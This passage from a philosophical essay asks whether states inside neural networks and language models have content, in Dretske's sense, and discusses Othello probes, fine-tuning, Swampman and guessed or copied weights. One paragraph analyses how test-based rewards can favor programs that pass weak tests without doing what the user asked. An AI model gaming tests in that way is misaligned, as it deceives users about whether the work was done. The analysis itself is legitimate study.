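Settling what a model's task is doesn't determine what a particular state is about. As Williams says, a model that only has to produce probable text might still use a representation of the real capitals. To continue a story in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the correct capital and then choose a different one. Another pretrained model might rely only on which words go together.

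He proposes an experiment to tell them apart, using cases in which the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, writers may mention Nigeria together with Lagos more often than with Abuja, its capital, and Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the common pairs of words more closely. If the first adjustment improves performance more, that is evidence that the model relies on the real pairs.

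The result depends on how we measure performance. Williams would score a pretrained model on how probable its continuations are, and a model fine-tuned on judged answers on how true its answers are. He criticizes an experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) on this ground. They used probes to find directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activations for a city away from its real location, the models became much worse at naming its country. But neither model had been fine-tuned with human judgments, so the researchers scored them by a standard they weren't trained to meet. Their result shows that the directions affect the answers, but a rival structure made of word statistics, which they didn't test, could also have produced it.

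### How far prediction alone can go

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about fine-tuning, but give pretraining more credit. The abstract of their 2023 preprint singled out models fine-tuned with human feedback. In a 2025 revision, they distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word, from its ultimate functions, which are whatever it achieves by doing so. In a simple example, judges rank pairs of answers only by how truthful they are, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. Training then favors the internal states that help produce true answers. A model that still makes things up can have such states, because the function sets a standard that the model may fail to meet.

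The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure that doesn't explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have meaning are separate matters, since a simple organism can have states with meaning and a complex system may have none.

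Dretske's account gives them a further reply. The state usually exists before fine-tuning starts, like the rat's visual state and unlike a hidden unit in a new network. If training on judged answers then strengthens the state's influence because the state correlated with the truth, this is close to recruitment. But recruitment requires fine-tuning to have changed that influence. If a pretrained model already answered "Paris" almost every time, rewarding that answer would hardly change its weights.

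In the revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière also make what they call a more controversial claim, that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. They argue that there are far more ways to express facts than there are facts, so a model that represents the facts themselves can predict text more efficiently. With, say, 200 countries and 1,000 ways of phrasing a sentence about a capital, a model would need 200,000 entries to store every sentence but only 1,200 to store the capitals and the phrasings separately.

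This is a good reason to expect that a model stores something like a capital for each country, but a weaker reason to think that it stores the real capital. After the move to Kraków, the most compact summary of the texts would still pair Poland with Warsaw, because the facts affect the texts only through the writers' beliefs.

In the abstract of the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that language models can meet both conditions even without images or a body, and no longer single out fine-tuning. But in a commentary for the Brains Blog after publication, they call fine-tuning their "most straightforward argument". They suggest "more tentatively" that predicting text may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in domains with formal rules, such as board games.

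### The Othello network

One example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. The game starts with White on d4 and e5 and Black on d5 and e4. If Black plays d3, the white disc on d4 lies between two black ones and turns black. White may now play c3, because that traps the disc on d4 between c3 and e5. The list of moves contains "d3" and "c3", but it doesn't record that the disc on d4 changed color.

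Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 26.2% of squares (about 17 per position) on a network with random weights and 1.7% (about one per position) on the trained network. Linear probes did little better than chance.

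Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes succeed if they predict whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's turn, so its color is an exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't compute. The first probes had looked for black and white, the categories natural to human spectators, but the network used "mine" and "yours".

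Nanda and colleagues also changed the activations so that a disc switched from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which shows that the network uses the state. In our example, switching d4 to "mine" on White's turn should remove c3 from the predicted moves, because it would no longer trap anything, and add d2, which would now trap the disc on d3.

Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard (2025) tested whether only one kind of network learns to represent an Othello board. According to The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models*, they trained seven language models on Othello moves, and all of them developed internal representations of the board. Models already trained on ordinary text, such as Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2, didn't consistently do better than the others. So the board representations don't seem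 to come from anything people have written about Othello.

In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues report that training a network on pictures of the Othello board as well as moves improved its predictions and made its internal representations more robust to changes that should make no difference to the game. A network trained on moves alone may therefore have states that depend partly on something besides the position.

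The accounts differ on what the "mine" and "yours" states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the states' function is to carry information about the current board, and that they are accurate or inaccurate depending on the actual state of the game. Williams holds that the network's task is still to predict probable moves, but that the board could be the structure it uses to do so. Someone who prefers a statistical description can say that each state is a function of the preceding moves, and that calling this function "the board" adds nothing. Dretske's account requires that the state gained its influence because it indicated the position. The training history fits this requirement, but it fits equally well if we replace "the position" with "this function of the moves".

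Williams's experiment can't decide between these readings. He notes that it works only if the two structures don't correspond perfectly, but the rules of Othello make the position and the moves correspond perfectly. Even the network's errors don't separate the two, because if it treats d4 as White's after Black plays d3, it is wrong about both the board and what follows from the moves.

For this reason, the Othello network is weak evidence about whether a language model's states are about Poland. It shows that a model can learn to track something its training text never mentions, which the octopus example might have led us to doubt. But the moves of a game completely determine the position, whereas no amount of text determines which city is Poland's capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that results like the Othello one probably extend to language only in limited domains.

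### What the raters believe

If pretraining leaves the question open, the case for states about the world depends on step 6 of Williams's argument, the claim that fine-tuning selects against false answers because they are false. Strictly, fine-tuning selects against answers that score badly. Raters reward what they believe to be true, and the reward model learns to imitate the raters.

Suppose a model gives "Kraków" a probability of 0.05 and "Warsaw" 0.95. In a simple form of reward training, the score from which the model computes the probability of "Kraków" changes in proportion to that probability times the reward for "Kraków" minus the average reward, or p × (reward − average). If the raters know about the move and give "Kraków" a reward of 1 and "Warsaw" 0, the average reward is 0.05 and the change is proportional to 0.05 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.0475, so "Kraków" becomes more probable. If they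 haven't heard about the move and give the opposite rewards, the average is 0.95 and the change is proportional to 0.05 × (0 − 0.95) = −0.0475, so the same rule makes the true answer less probable.

The reward model adds another source of error. Suppose the raters choose the true answer in 90% of pairs, the reward model agrees with the raters 80% of the time, and the two kinds of mistakes are independent. The reward model then prefers the true answer in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of pairs, so it agrees with the raters more often than it picks the true answer. Its mistakes may also be systematic. Like any network, it may rely on an easily learned feature such as a confident tone, and the language model will then learn to sound confident. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' choices, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, but they still depend on what the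 raters believe.

One can defend Williams by returning to the frog. Food also affects the frog's habits only through intermediate signals, such as those from its stomach, but we don't conclude that the frog's visual state is about its stomach. We take the state to be about food, because food normally produces those signals. Similarly, raters approve of "Paris" because Paris is the capital of France and they found that out. When their approval depends on the truth in this way, we can say that training favored true answers and not only answers that raters approved of. But if raters share a popular mistake, the truth doesn't explain their ratings, and we can say only that training favored what they believed.

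This would give different contents to states that deal with different facts, unless one mechanism handles many facts together. The experiment with capitals suggests that such mechanisms exist, since adding the same numbers worked for Poland, China and Somalia. If raters approved of that mechanism's answers about nearly 200 countries because the answers were true, it is reasonable to say that its function is to give the real capital. It then makes a mistake when it answers "Warsaw" after the move, even if every rater approves. To say this of any particular fine-tuned model, we would need to know that the judged examples included questions about capitals, and that those examples changed or maintained the mechanism's influence. We can't infer either from the fact that the model was fine-tuned for honesty.

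### Rewards from proofs and program tests

Developers now also train models on rewards that don't depend on a rater's opinion. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. For code, a set of tests runs the model's program and checks its outputs. These rewards avoid the problem of raters' beliefs but raise questions about what exactly the proof checker or the tests check.

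Formal proofs resemble Othello. Unless the checker is faulty, it accepts exactly the valid proofs, so the same proofs count as errors whether the standard is validity or the checker's acceptance. But if a person mistranslates an ordinary mathematical question into the checker's language, the model is rewarded for proving a different theorem. Training can therefore give the model's states the function of tracking what follows from the formal statement, but not what the person meant by it.

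Program tests can leave the content of a model's states more indeterminate. Suppose a model must write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs 2 and 5, 1 and 3, and 4 and 9. A program that always returns the second number passes all three, so it earns the same reward as a correct program, with the same effect on the weights. Training on such tasks may favor states that track "what passes these tests" over states that track "what the user asked for". A test with 7 and 2 would fail this program but pass a correct one. An investigator can run a program on new inputs far more easily than change a country's capital, so it is often practical to find out whether training rewarded programs that passed the tests without doing what the user asked.

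Training on program tests can also teach a model something that contradicts what people write. Suppose a program's manual describes it as sorting lists from smallest to largest, but it actually sorts them from largest to smallest. Pretraining on the manual favors the false claim, just as it favors "Warsaw" after the move. But code that relies on the claim fails its tests. If the model learns to write code that allows for the real order, and a state gained its influence by helping with this, there is good reason to think the state is about what the program does rather than how the manual describes it.

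Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point in their commentary on recent robot models that train on images, body positions and actions together. Some of those models' states survive training because they help choose actions that achieve the intended result. They argue that a camera alone isn't enough for a model to represent the world, because a model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels if its training never rewarded anything more.

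None of this extends automatically to facts that no program can check. A model that has learned from tests what a piece of software does hasn't learned to track capitals. If developers automatically grade its answers about capitals against an answer key, the reward depends on who wrote the key and when. Even when rewards are checkable, the content of the resulting states may be hard to put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that such content is partly "alien", because a model may track whatever matters for its reward without dividing the world up as we do. Researchers could easily translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white once they had thought of them. The content of other states may not fit either category, words or the world.

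## Whether a past correlation can explain a present output

Suppose a hidden unit in the sonar network was active for echoes from the cylinder during training, gradient descent strengthened its connection to the "cylinder" output for that reason, and the unit therefore has the function of indicating the cylinder. It is still not obvious that these facts explain why the network's output was "cylinder" for one particular echo this morning. *Dretske and His Critics* (1991) contains essays on this problem by Jaegwon Kim, Terence Horgan, Robert Cummins, Daniel Dennett and others, with Dretske's response to each, and philosophers have raised further objections since.

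### Explaining the wiring instead of the event

In Lockery and Stich's example, an owner connects a thermostat to his garage door so that the door opens when the day gets warmer and lets the dog out. If a visitor asks why the door has just opened, the answer is that the day got warmer. The owner's wish to let the dog out explains only why he made the connection. Critics objected that Dretske likewise explains why the wiring exists when the question is why an event happened. When we ask why Fred walked into the kitchen, we want to know how his belief that there was beer in the fridge mattered to this trip, but Dretske explains only why beliefs of that type lead to trips of that type.

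Dretske defends his view by saying that behavior is the process of C's causing M, not just the movement M. Ludwig thinks Dretske is right to stress this difference, but it doesn't settle the matter. We can explain a process by what started it as well as by what set it up. For example, a drop in temperature is a good answer to "Why did the thermostat turn on the heater?"

The question "Why did the network answer 'cylinder'?" is ambiguous in the same way. Dretske's account explains only why the network is wired as it is, so the output itself still needs a separate explanation.

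Ludwig has another objection, which he calls the plasticity of behavior. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on my other beliefs and desires. If the belief got its content by coming to cause one movement, that content can't explain why the belief later causes a different one. The problem hardly arises for the sonar network, which has only two possible outputs. But it may arise for a language model, where the same state may contribute to an answer in French, a refusal and a line of code.

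Dretske could say that a state acquires its content by acquiring a flexible role in producing behavior. Ludwig doubts that any learning process could build such a role, because simple reinforcement links one state to one movement. Gradient descent, however, adjusts a unit's incoming weights according to its effects on all the outputs at once. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 0.4 to the "cylinder" output and −0.3 to the "rock" output, and the errors at those outputs are 0.5 and −0.5. The change in the unit's incoming weights is proportional to 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.5) × (−0.3) = 0.35, of which 0.15 comes from its effect on "rock". In a language model, the same rule adds up a unit's effects on many outputs in many contexts. Flexibility is therefore less of a problem for networks than for Dretske's rat, though training explains an output less well the less that output resembles anything that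 affected the weights.

### Whether the weights make the history redundant

One fact screens off another from an effect if, once we know the first, the second makes no difference to the effect's probability. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, use a row of falling dominoes as an example. To explain why the third tile falls, we need only the fall of the second, because the first tile affects the third only through the second. They think a causal explanation can likewise leave out a representation's history.

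In a trained network, the screening off is exact:

probability of the output, given the weights, the input and the history = probability of the output, given the weights and the input

If we can calculate that the sonar network gives "cylinder" an activation of 0.8 for an echo, finding out that the network went through its training set 300 times will not change that figure.

But the same reasoning would rule out much more than the history. Once we know the 12 hidden activations and the 24 weights that lead from them to the outputs, the echo's 60 numbers make no difference to the verdict, and once we know the sums that reach the two output units, the hidden activations make no difference either. If a screened-off fact explained nothing, the echo would have no part in explaining the verdict. "Ann pushed the first tile" is a good answer to why the third one fell, even though the fall of the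 second tile screens off her push. Screening off shows that the history affects the output only through the weights, which is compatible with Dretske's account.

What the history adds depends on the question:

| Question | What answers it | What the training history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Why "cylinder" for this echo and "rock" for the one before? | The differences between the two lists of 60 numbers, given the weights | Nothing, since the weights were the same both times |
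| Why does this echo lead to "cylinder" and not to "rock"? | The 744 weights | An explanation of why the network has weights that do this |
| Why do networks with different random starts all answer "cylinder" to such echoes? | What their training had in common | The whole answer, since their weights differ |

Dretske's account belongs in the middle row, where someone could reasonably stop at the weights. The bottom row gives a reason to go further. In case A, where one input always matched the target and the other matched it 90% of the time, gradient descent approaches weights of 1 and 0 from any starting point. The final weights would explain each network separately, but not why they all end up the same. The correlations in the training data explain that, and they also help predict how a network will turn out before it is trained.

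Correlations alone can't always explain the final weights. In case B, both inputs correlated perfectly with the target, but the second was twice as large. The correlations explain why the first weight plus twice the second ends at 1. We also need the starting weights to explain why training ended at 0.2 and 0.4 instead of 0.68 and 0.16, which satisfy the same equation.

### Kim's worry and Dretske's concession

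The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* discusses Kim's general worry that a sufficient physical cause of behavior leaves nothing for a separate mental cause to contribute. Maestrello's *An Argument for a Quasi-Dretskian Approach to Causal Explanation* (2013) describes Dretske's answer as a "two explananda strategy", in which physical and psychological explanations don't compete because they explain different things. Maestrello finds flaws in the strategy but still thinks it is valuable for explaining certain events.

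Ludwig, who cites Kim for the general form of the problem, replies that the wiring has a physical explanation too. A neuroscientist could in principle describe how every connection in the rat's brain changed without saying what any state indicated. This is easy to do for a network, because anyone with the starting weights, the training data and the order of the examples can repeat the updates and arrive at the final weights without considering what any state means. So if physical causes compete with meaning to explain the output, they compete just as much to explain the wiring.

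According to Ludwig, Dretske conceded in his 1991 replies that *Explaining Behavior* had not clearly distinguished two problems. The first is whether psychological and neurophysiological explanations can both be true, which Horgan called the problem of the explanatory exclusion of psychology. The second is how meaning can explain behavior if it is not intrinsic to the brain and depends on relations to other things. Dretske agreed that his account should mainly address the second. Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Fred I. Dretske* lists these replies, which answer Kim, Horgan, Cummins and Dennett, under "Learning" and "Explanation and Meaning".

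The arithmetic of training poses much less of a problem for this narrower project. When gradient descent averages error times activation, it uses a relation between the unit and the labels over the whole training set. Nobody could discover that relation by examining the unit alone. A complete physical history of the weights therefore includes the correlation that Dretske's explanation cites.

Ludwig was not satisfied by the concession. He objects that Dretske made content a relation to the past only so that it could explain behavior. If the real difficulty were that content is relational, Dretske could have avoided it by not making content relational. Ludwig's own model is a desk that holds up a computer. Either the desk's solidity or electrostatic forces can explain why the computer doesn't sink through, and the two explanations don't compete because the desk's microstructure accounts for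 its solidity. If content is like solidity, we should look for it in a trained network's present weights and activations.

### A function that arrives too late

Ludwig's deeper objection is that the meaning of the rat's state C arises too late to explain how C came to cause the pressing. On Dretske's account, C acquires its function, and therefore its meaning, only when learning connects it to the pressing. By the time C means anything, it already causes the pressing.

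Ludwig also makes the objection by substituting Dretske's definition of "represents" into the explanation. For Dretske, "C represents F" amounts to "C causes some movement because it indicated F." So if C causes the movement M because it represents F, what explains this is the fact that C causes some movement because it indicated F. Ludwig assumes that whatever explains why C causes M also explains why C causes some movement, so that fact would also have to explain why C causes some movement. But it already includes the explanation, which is just that C indicated F. If Dretske said instead that "represents" means only "indicated", almost everything would represent something, since anything that has existed for a while has indicated something.

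The assumption in the middle of this argument is questionable. A customer's dislike of meat may explain why he ordered the fish rather than the steak without explaining why he ordered anything. Dretske similarly asks why C causes M rather than some other movement. But Ludwig's point about the order of events doesn't depend on this assumption.

Dretske replied at a conference in 1991 that a state's meaning points to the facts that shaped it. Calling a mark on a wall a bullet hole explains the mark similarly, by implying what made it. Ludwig thinks this gives up Dretske's project, which was to show that reasons are causally relevant to behavior, and he asks why we don't just cite what C used to indicate. *Mental Causation* suggests a way to defend Dretske's reply. It argues that reasons can explain behavior without causing it, so we can accept the worry's premises without concluding that reasons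 are irrelevant to behavior.

Early training affects a hidden unit's later training through the size of its weights, not through any function the unit has acquired. If an early update raises the unit's outgoing weight from 0.4 to 0.44 because the unit was correlated with the cylinder, the next change in its incoming weights will be 10% larger, other things being equal. But that change would be just as large if the weight had been 0.44 at the random start. So Ludwig's objection also holds for networks. The unit's past correlation with the cylinder can be a good explanation of its influence, and saying that it has this influence because it means "cylinder" is at most a shorter way to refer to the same history.

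### Hofmann and Schulte's argument

Hofmann and Schulte (2014) take this line of criticism further in *The structuring causes of behavior*. They understand Dretske to claim that the structuring causes of behavior are meaning facts, which are historical facts about an internal state's function of indicating something. They argue in three steps that the structuring causes are something else.

1. **Meanings become too fine-grained.** If meaning facts are structuring causes, Dretske has to distinguish meanings much more finely than we ordinarily do. Imagine two rats that get food when a light is on, one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. We would say that each has a state that means "the light is on". But learning connected that state to pressing in one rat and to pulling in the other. If the state's meaning has to explain the connection, it apparently has to differ between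 the rats. By the same reasoning, a hidden unit in the sonar network would have one meaning for its connection to the "cylinder" output and another for its connection to "rock", though it has only one activation for each echo.

2. **Information facts do the job better.** Suppose we accept these fine distinctions. A meaning fact about C is that C has the function of indicating F because of its role in learning. Part of this is a simpler fact, that C carried information about F. Hofmann and Schulte argue that such information facts help to make up meaning facts but are distinct from them, and are better candidates for structuring causes. In the rat's case, C already indicated the light before C had any function. This fits Ludwig's conclusion that past indication did the shaping.

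3. **Co-instantiation does it better still.** Two properties are co-instantiated when they actually occur together. For Dretske, carrying information requires more than this, because the connection has to be lawful and not a coincidence. Hofmann and Schulte conclude that even information facts are not the real structuring causes, and that the actual occurrences of the properties together are.

The last step is particularly convincing for networks because the update rule uses only the examples in the training set. Suppose the training set has ten examples and 60,000 inputs, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss for every example. On average, about 59 inputs (60,000 ÷ 1,024) will match the target on all ten. None of these inputs indicates the target in Dretske's sense, since they match it by luck. But if all the weights start at zero, gradient descent gives each of these inputs the same weight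 as a genuine indicator with the same values.

Dretske accepted that the mere association between an indicator and what it indicates is causally relevant to recruitment. He could add that lawful connections explain why some associations are so regular. Coin flips would match the correct labels of all 208 sonar echoes about once in 4 × 10^62 tries, so a unit that matches them all almost certainly does so for some reason other than luck. Indication would then explain the weights indirectly, by explaining the co-occurrences that changed them.

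On an eleventh example, each of the 59 lucky inputs has only an even chance of matching the target, whereas a lawful indicator will match it again. The sonar networks classified about 90% of their test echoes correctly, so they had probably learned more than coincidences. Hofmann and Schulte seem to be right about what changes the weights. Indication is still needed to explain why the resulting outputs are reliable, though Dretske claimed that it explained something else.

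This argument applies whether or not learning stops. An animal that happened to get food several times just after turning left might also learn to turn left. But we know a network's learning rule exactly, whereas we have to infer from an animal's behavior what its brain responds to.

### How a distant cause reaches the weights

In Dretske's account, a pure desire for a result is the tendency to connect an indicator to a movement when the movement brings that result. Ludwig objects that this tendency responds only to stimuli that reach the animal, such as the taste of food, and that these stimuli reinforce the connection regardless of which distant condition the animal's internal state indicates. Similarly, a simulation that produced the same numbers and labels would have given the sonar network the same weights, so it may seem wrong to mention metal when explaining those weights.

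Much of the answer is the same as with the dominoes, since a cause that works through intermediate steps is still a cause. The simulation doesn't change this, just as a particular knife can have made a cut even if a different knife could have left the same one.

The cylinder also explains the relation between the numbers and the labels that training responds to. Neither the numbers nor the labels can explain this relation separately, but the cylinder affected both. Its shape and material determined the echo, and the echo is labeled "M" because the cylinder was in front of the sonar. If the numbers came from a simulation, the programmer's choices would play the same role.

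This reply works only if the distant fact accounts for the relation. If Poland moved its capital and writers didn't notice, they would still write "Warsaw" after "the capital of Poland is" because of their belief, not the city's actual status. An investigator who cites a distant fact therefore has to check each link between it and the training data.

This difficulty is smaller for animals than for a network that learns from a fixed set of examples. What a rat does affects what it sees and feels next, so if it is wrong about something at a distance, it may find out by approaching it. During pretraining, a language model's outputs don't change the text that comes next. The difficulty is also smaller for a model trained on program tests, because the results depend on the code it writes.

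### History outside the system

The philosopher Mark Bickhard objects that a state's history lies outside the system that has the state. As Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya present the argument, this history can't play a causal role within the system, and only an outside observer could grasp it. But the observer would have to represent the state, the thing it stands for and their past relation. Those representations would need another observer, and so on without end.

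The reply about the dominoes also applies to the claim about causal roles. The training history is not part of the present network, but it is why the network has these weights. The regress assumes that a thing can have a property that depends on its history only if someone knows that history, but rocks that formed from lava were volcanic before there were geologists. If a state's content depends on its past, the state can have that content even if the training records are lost.

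Bickhard's more serious complaint is that a system should be able to discover its own errors. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake can look again and see the mistake. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya contrast this with a network that judges age from pictures of faces and has learned to respond to wrinkles. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", they say, it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it correctly detected the wrinkles.

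One proposed alternative design has a unit for "salt" that becomes active when the network looks at something white. The unit comes with expectations, including that the substance will taste salty. If the network tastes the substance and detects no saltiness, an error unit becomes active and inhibits the "salt" unit. A simulated network could choose between salt and sugar in this way. This standard of error doesn't refer to any history, because the mismatch itself changes the network's state. But it doesn't distinguish salt from any other white, salty substance, so it leaves part of the question about content unanswered.

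Bickhard's demand is also stricter than our ordinary idea of error. A bird that avoids a harmless viceroy butterfly never finds out that the butterfly was edible, but it still seems to have mistaken the viceroy for something poisonous. Dretske's account can allow for mistakes that an animal never discovers.

### What changes when learning stops

To see how frozen weights affect these arguments, suppose that after training, input 2 in case B starts to take the opposite sign from the target. When the target is 1, the output is now −0.6, and because the weights are frozen, the unit will get the sign wrong on every example from then on.

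A unit that continues to learn has an error of 1.6 on such an example. One step at the original learning rate of 0.1 changes its weights to 0.36 and 0.08 and its output to 0.2, which has the correct sign. After many steps the weights settle at 0.52 and −0.24, and the output is 1.

Animals are usually more like the unit that continues to learn. If the light stops predicting food, the rat will gradually stop pressing the lever. So the light still makes the rat press partly because it still predicts food. This weakens Ludwig's objection about the order of events, because C, after acquiring its function, continues to control the pressing by doing what it is supposed to do. Although the indication maintains the connection, and not the function, the two exist at the same time in the rat. In a frozen network, what a state indicates now has no effect on its connections.

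The screening-off argument also applies less broadly to animals than to networks with frozen weights. A rat's present connections may determine what it does this second, but not what it will do next month, because it will have learned more by then. Frozen weights determine a network's response to every input it will ever receive.

Freezing the weights also removes the counterpart of desire. The rat's tendency to strengthen whatever leads to food is part of the animal and remains after any particular lesson. For a network, the corresponding tendency belongs to the training procedure, which compares outputs with targets and changes the weights, and it ends when training stops. Dretske explains behavior by belief and desire together, so even if the sonar unit counted as a primitive belief, only the belief half of his explanation would apply to the trained network.

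Language models can still correct some mistakes while their weights are frozen. A model may write a program, run it, read the error message and write a better version. The error message changes the model's activations and therefore what it does next. This partly meets Bickhard's demand, since the model can respond to its own mistake. But if the model starts again without the error message in its input, it is as likely to make the mistake as before, unless its developers train it further on what happened.

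## Networks with the same weights and a different past

If a state's content depends on how training shaped it, two networks could have identical weights, give the same output for every input, and still differ in what their states are about. The same problem arises in a story Donald Davidson told in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Many philosophers feel sure that Swampman has thoughts, and they count this against any account that ties content to the past.

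### Replies to Swampman

Davidson accepted that Swampman's states have no content, and so did Dretske and Millikan. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, uses the example of a heart attack to explain the reasoning. Suppose a clot blocks one of Lalor's arteries just as a duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest. Something is wrong with Lalor, because natural selection favored hearts for pumping blood, but nothing is wrong with the duplicate, because nothing in its past settled what the thing in its chest is supposed to do. If content requires a standard of error, and only a history can supply one, the duplicate's brain states have no content either.

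On Dretske's account, Swampman could presumably acquire beliefs later by learning, as the rat does. But Millikan and Neander, according to Lalor, hold that learning has to build on abilities that evolution has already given a function, so Swampman can acquire only what Neander calls "replica-beliefs". Shea takes a position in between. Landau and Keren report that for him Swampman has no settled content at first, but gains it once feedback begins to stabilize his behavior.

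Lalor thinks states can gain content within moments. If Swampman appears waving his hand with a fly in front of him, his eyes will follow the fly and he will keep waving, but he will stop if there is no fly. Lalor claims this brief contact is enough to make Swampman's states about the fly. But if something moved Swampman from planet to planet before he could finish looking at anything, his states would be about nothing, because they would have no tie to any one place.

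A frozen network can't gain content by Shea's route, since feedback no longer changes its weights. Lalor's route may be open to a language model that runs programs and reads the results, but it is hardly open to the sonar network, which takes in one list of numbers and outputs one classification.

The philosopher David Papineau replied that the story doesn't matter. As the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* summarizes him, a theory of content is like the claim that water is H2O, which only has to fit the actual world, not every case we can imagine. But this defense is weaker for networks, because people do get working weights without the usual training.

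### Exact copies

A trained network is stored as a file of numbers, so anyone with the file can copy it exactly. Developers routinely copy popular language models to run them on many computers at once, and none of the copies went through training.

Dretske's third condition is that learning in the same system gave a state its control over outputs. If "the same system" means the same hardware, no copy has content, and the original loses its content when its developers move it off the computers that trained it. Treating a copy as a continuation of the system that learned makes more sense. The copy's weights depend on the training just as the original's do, because different training would have produced different weights to copy.

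Dretske's moth is an obstacle to this answer, because it also has connections that it inherited and never learned. But the moth's ancestors didn't learn those connections either, and genes can't pass on what an ancestor learned. A copied network does inherit what one particular network learned. Dretske's comparison with a forged $100 bill doesn't settle the matter, because a copy of a letter means what the original means.

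### Weights found by guessing

A method called guess-and-check produces the nearest thing to a real Swampman. A program draws all of a network's weights at random and tests the network on the training examples. If the network makes any mistake, the program redraws all the weights. It never calculates a gradient or adjusts a weight.

In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared this method with gradient descent in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used LeNet, an early design for recognizing images, with more than 10,000 weights drawn from between −1 and 1, to sort handwritten digits or small photographs into two classes. There were 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images. A network of this size can classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly, so fitting the training data doesn't guarantee accuracy on the test images. Yet the guessed networks did about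 as well on them as networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed that weights that generalize well take up more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, which they called the "volume hypothesis".

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, had studied a similar idea with networks whose weights can take only two values. They found that the rise in average accuracy with more examples depends only on the mix of good and bad networks before any learning. To see why, suppose that one random network in 1,000 is right about 95% of all cases and the rest are right about 50%. A good network passes a test of 16 random examples with a probability of 0.95^16 ≈ 0.44, and a bad one with a probability of 0.5^16 ≈ 0.000015. Out of a million random networks, about 440 good ones and 15 bad ones will pass. On average, these will be right about 93.5%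 of new cases, although the test only selected networks and did not improve any of them.

This works only if random networks include enough good ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that they do because networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, which generalize if they fit the training data.

Peleg and Hein (2024) found in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the comparison had been unfair to gradient descent. They fitted 2,000 LeNets by guessing and 2,000 by gradient descent to 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. The guessed networks averaged 82.8% on test images, and gradient descent starting from weights between −1 and 1 averaged 83.6%. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are right, and learning almost stops. With better starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The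 change did not help guessing, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change how this network classifies images. Chiang and colleagues had also compared only networks with similar losses, and they acknowledged in their slides that gradient descent would have looked much better without that restriction.

How the gap changes with scale is less clear. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many networks with two-valued weights reach each combination of training and test accuracy. They found that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. The effect of network size is unsettled. Peleg and Hein found that adding layers hurt guessed networks, while widening layers mostly did not affect them. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that, for a simpler kind of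 model, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth.

These results bear on Skokowski's premise that weights able to do a task hardly ever occur without the learning history. He is right about any single random draw. If random networks did no better than coin tosses, one in 65,536 would fit 16 labels, so finding 2,000 of them would take about 131 million draws. Each additional label doubles the number of draws needed, so nobody will find a language model by drawing weights at random.

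But Skokowski's argument needs the weights to carry information about their history, and the experiments show that very different histories can produce weights that do the same task. If the history means "gradient descent on labeled examples", the weights don't guarantee it. If it means "some process that tested the network against labeled examples", guess-and-check counts, and the premise still holds in practice. But this broader reading leaves out the learning that Dretske thought gives states their content. No connection in a guessed network grew stronger because of what a state indicated, so the test explains why people kept the network but not why it has those weights.

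Garson's account has the same implication for a different reason. Each guess passes or fails regardless of the others, so the guesses don't compete, just as rocks on a beach don't. On Shea's account, the network may have content if keeping it because its answers were right counts as stabilizing its behavior. It would then acquire that content when it passed the test, although passing changed nothing inside it.

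### Compiled transformers

*Tracr* (2023) introduces a tool that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A person writes the program in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer's parts can do, such as gathering values from other positions in a text. The tool then assigns each step to a layer and sets the weights to carry it out, without using training examples or a loss function. According to the paper, the method won't produce a full language model, but researchers can use the compiled networks to test their interpretation tools, because they know what every part does.

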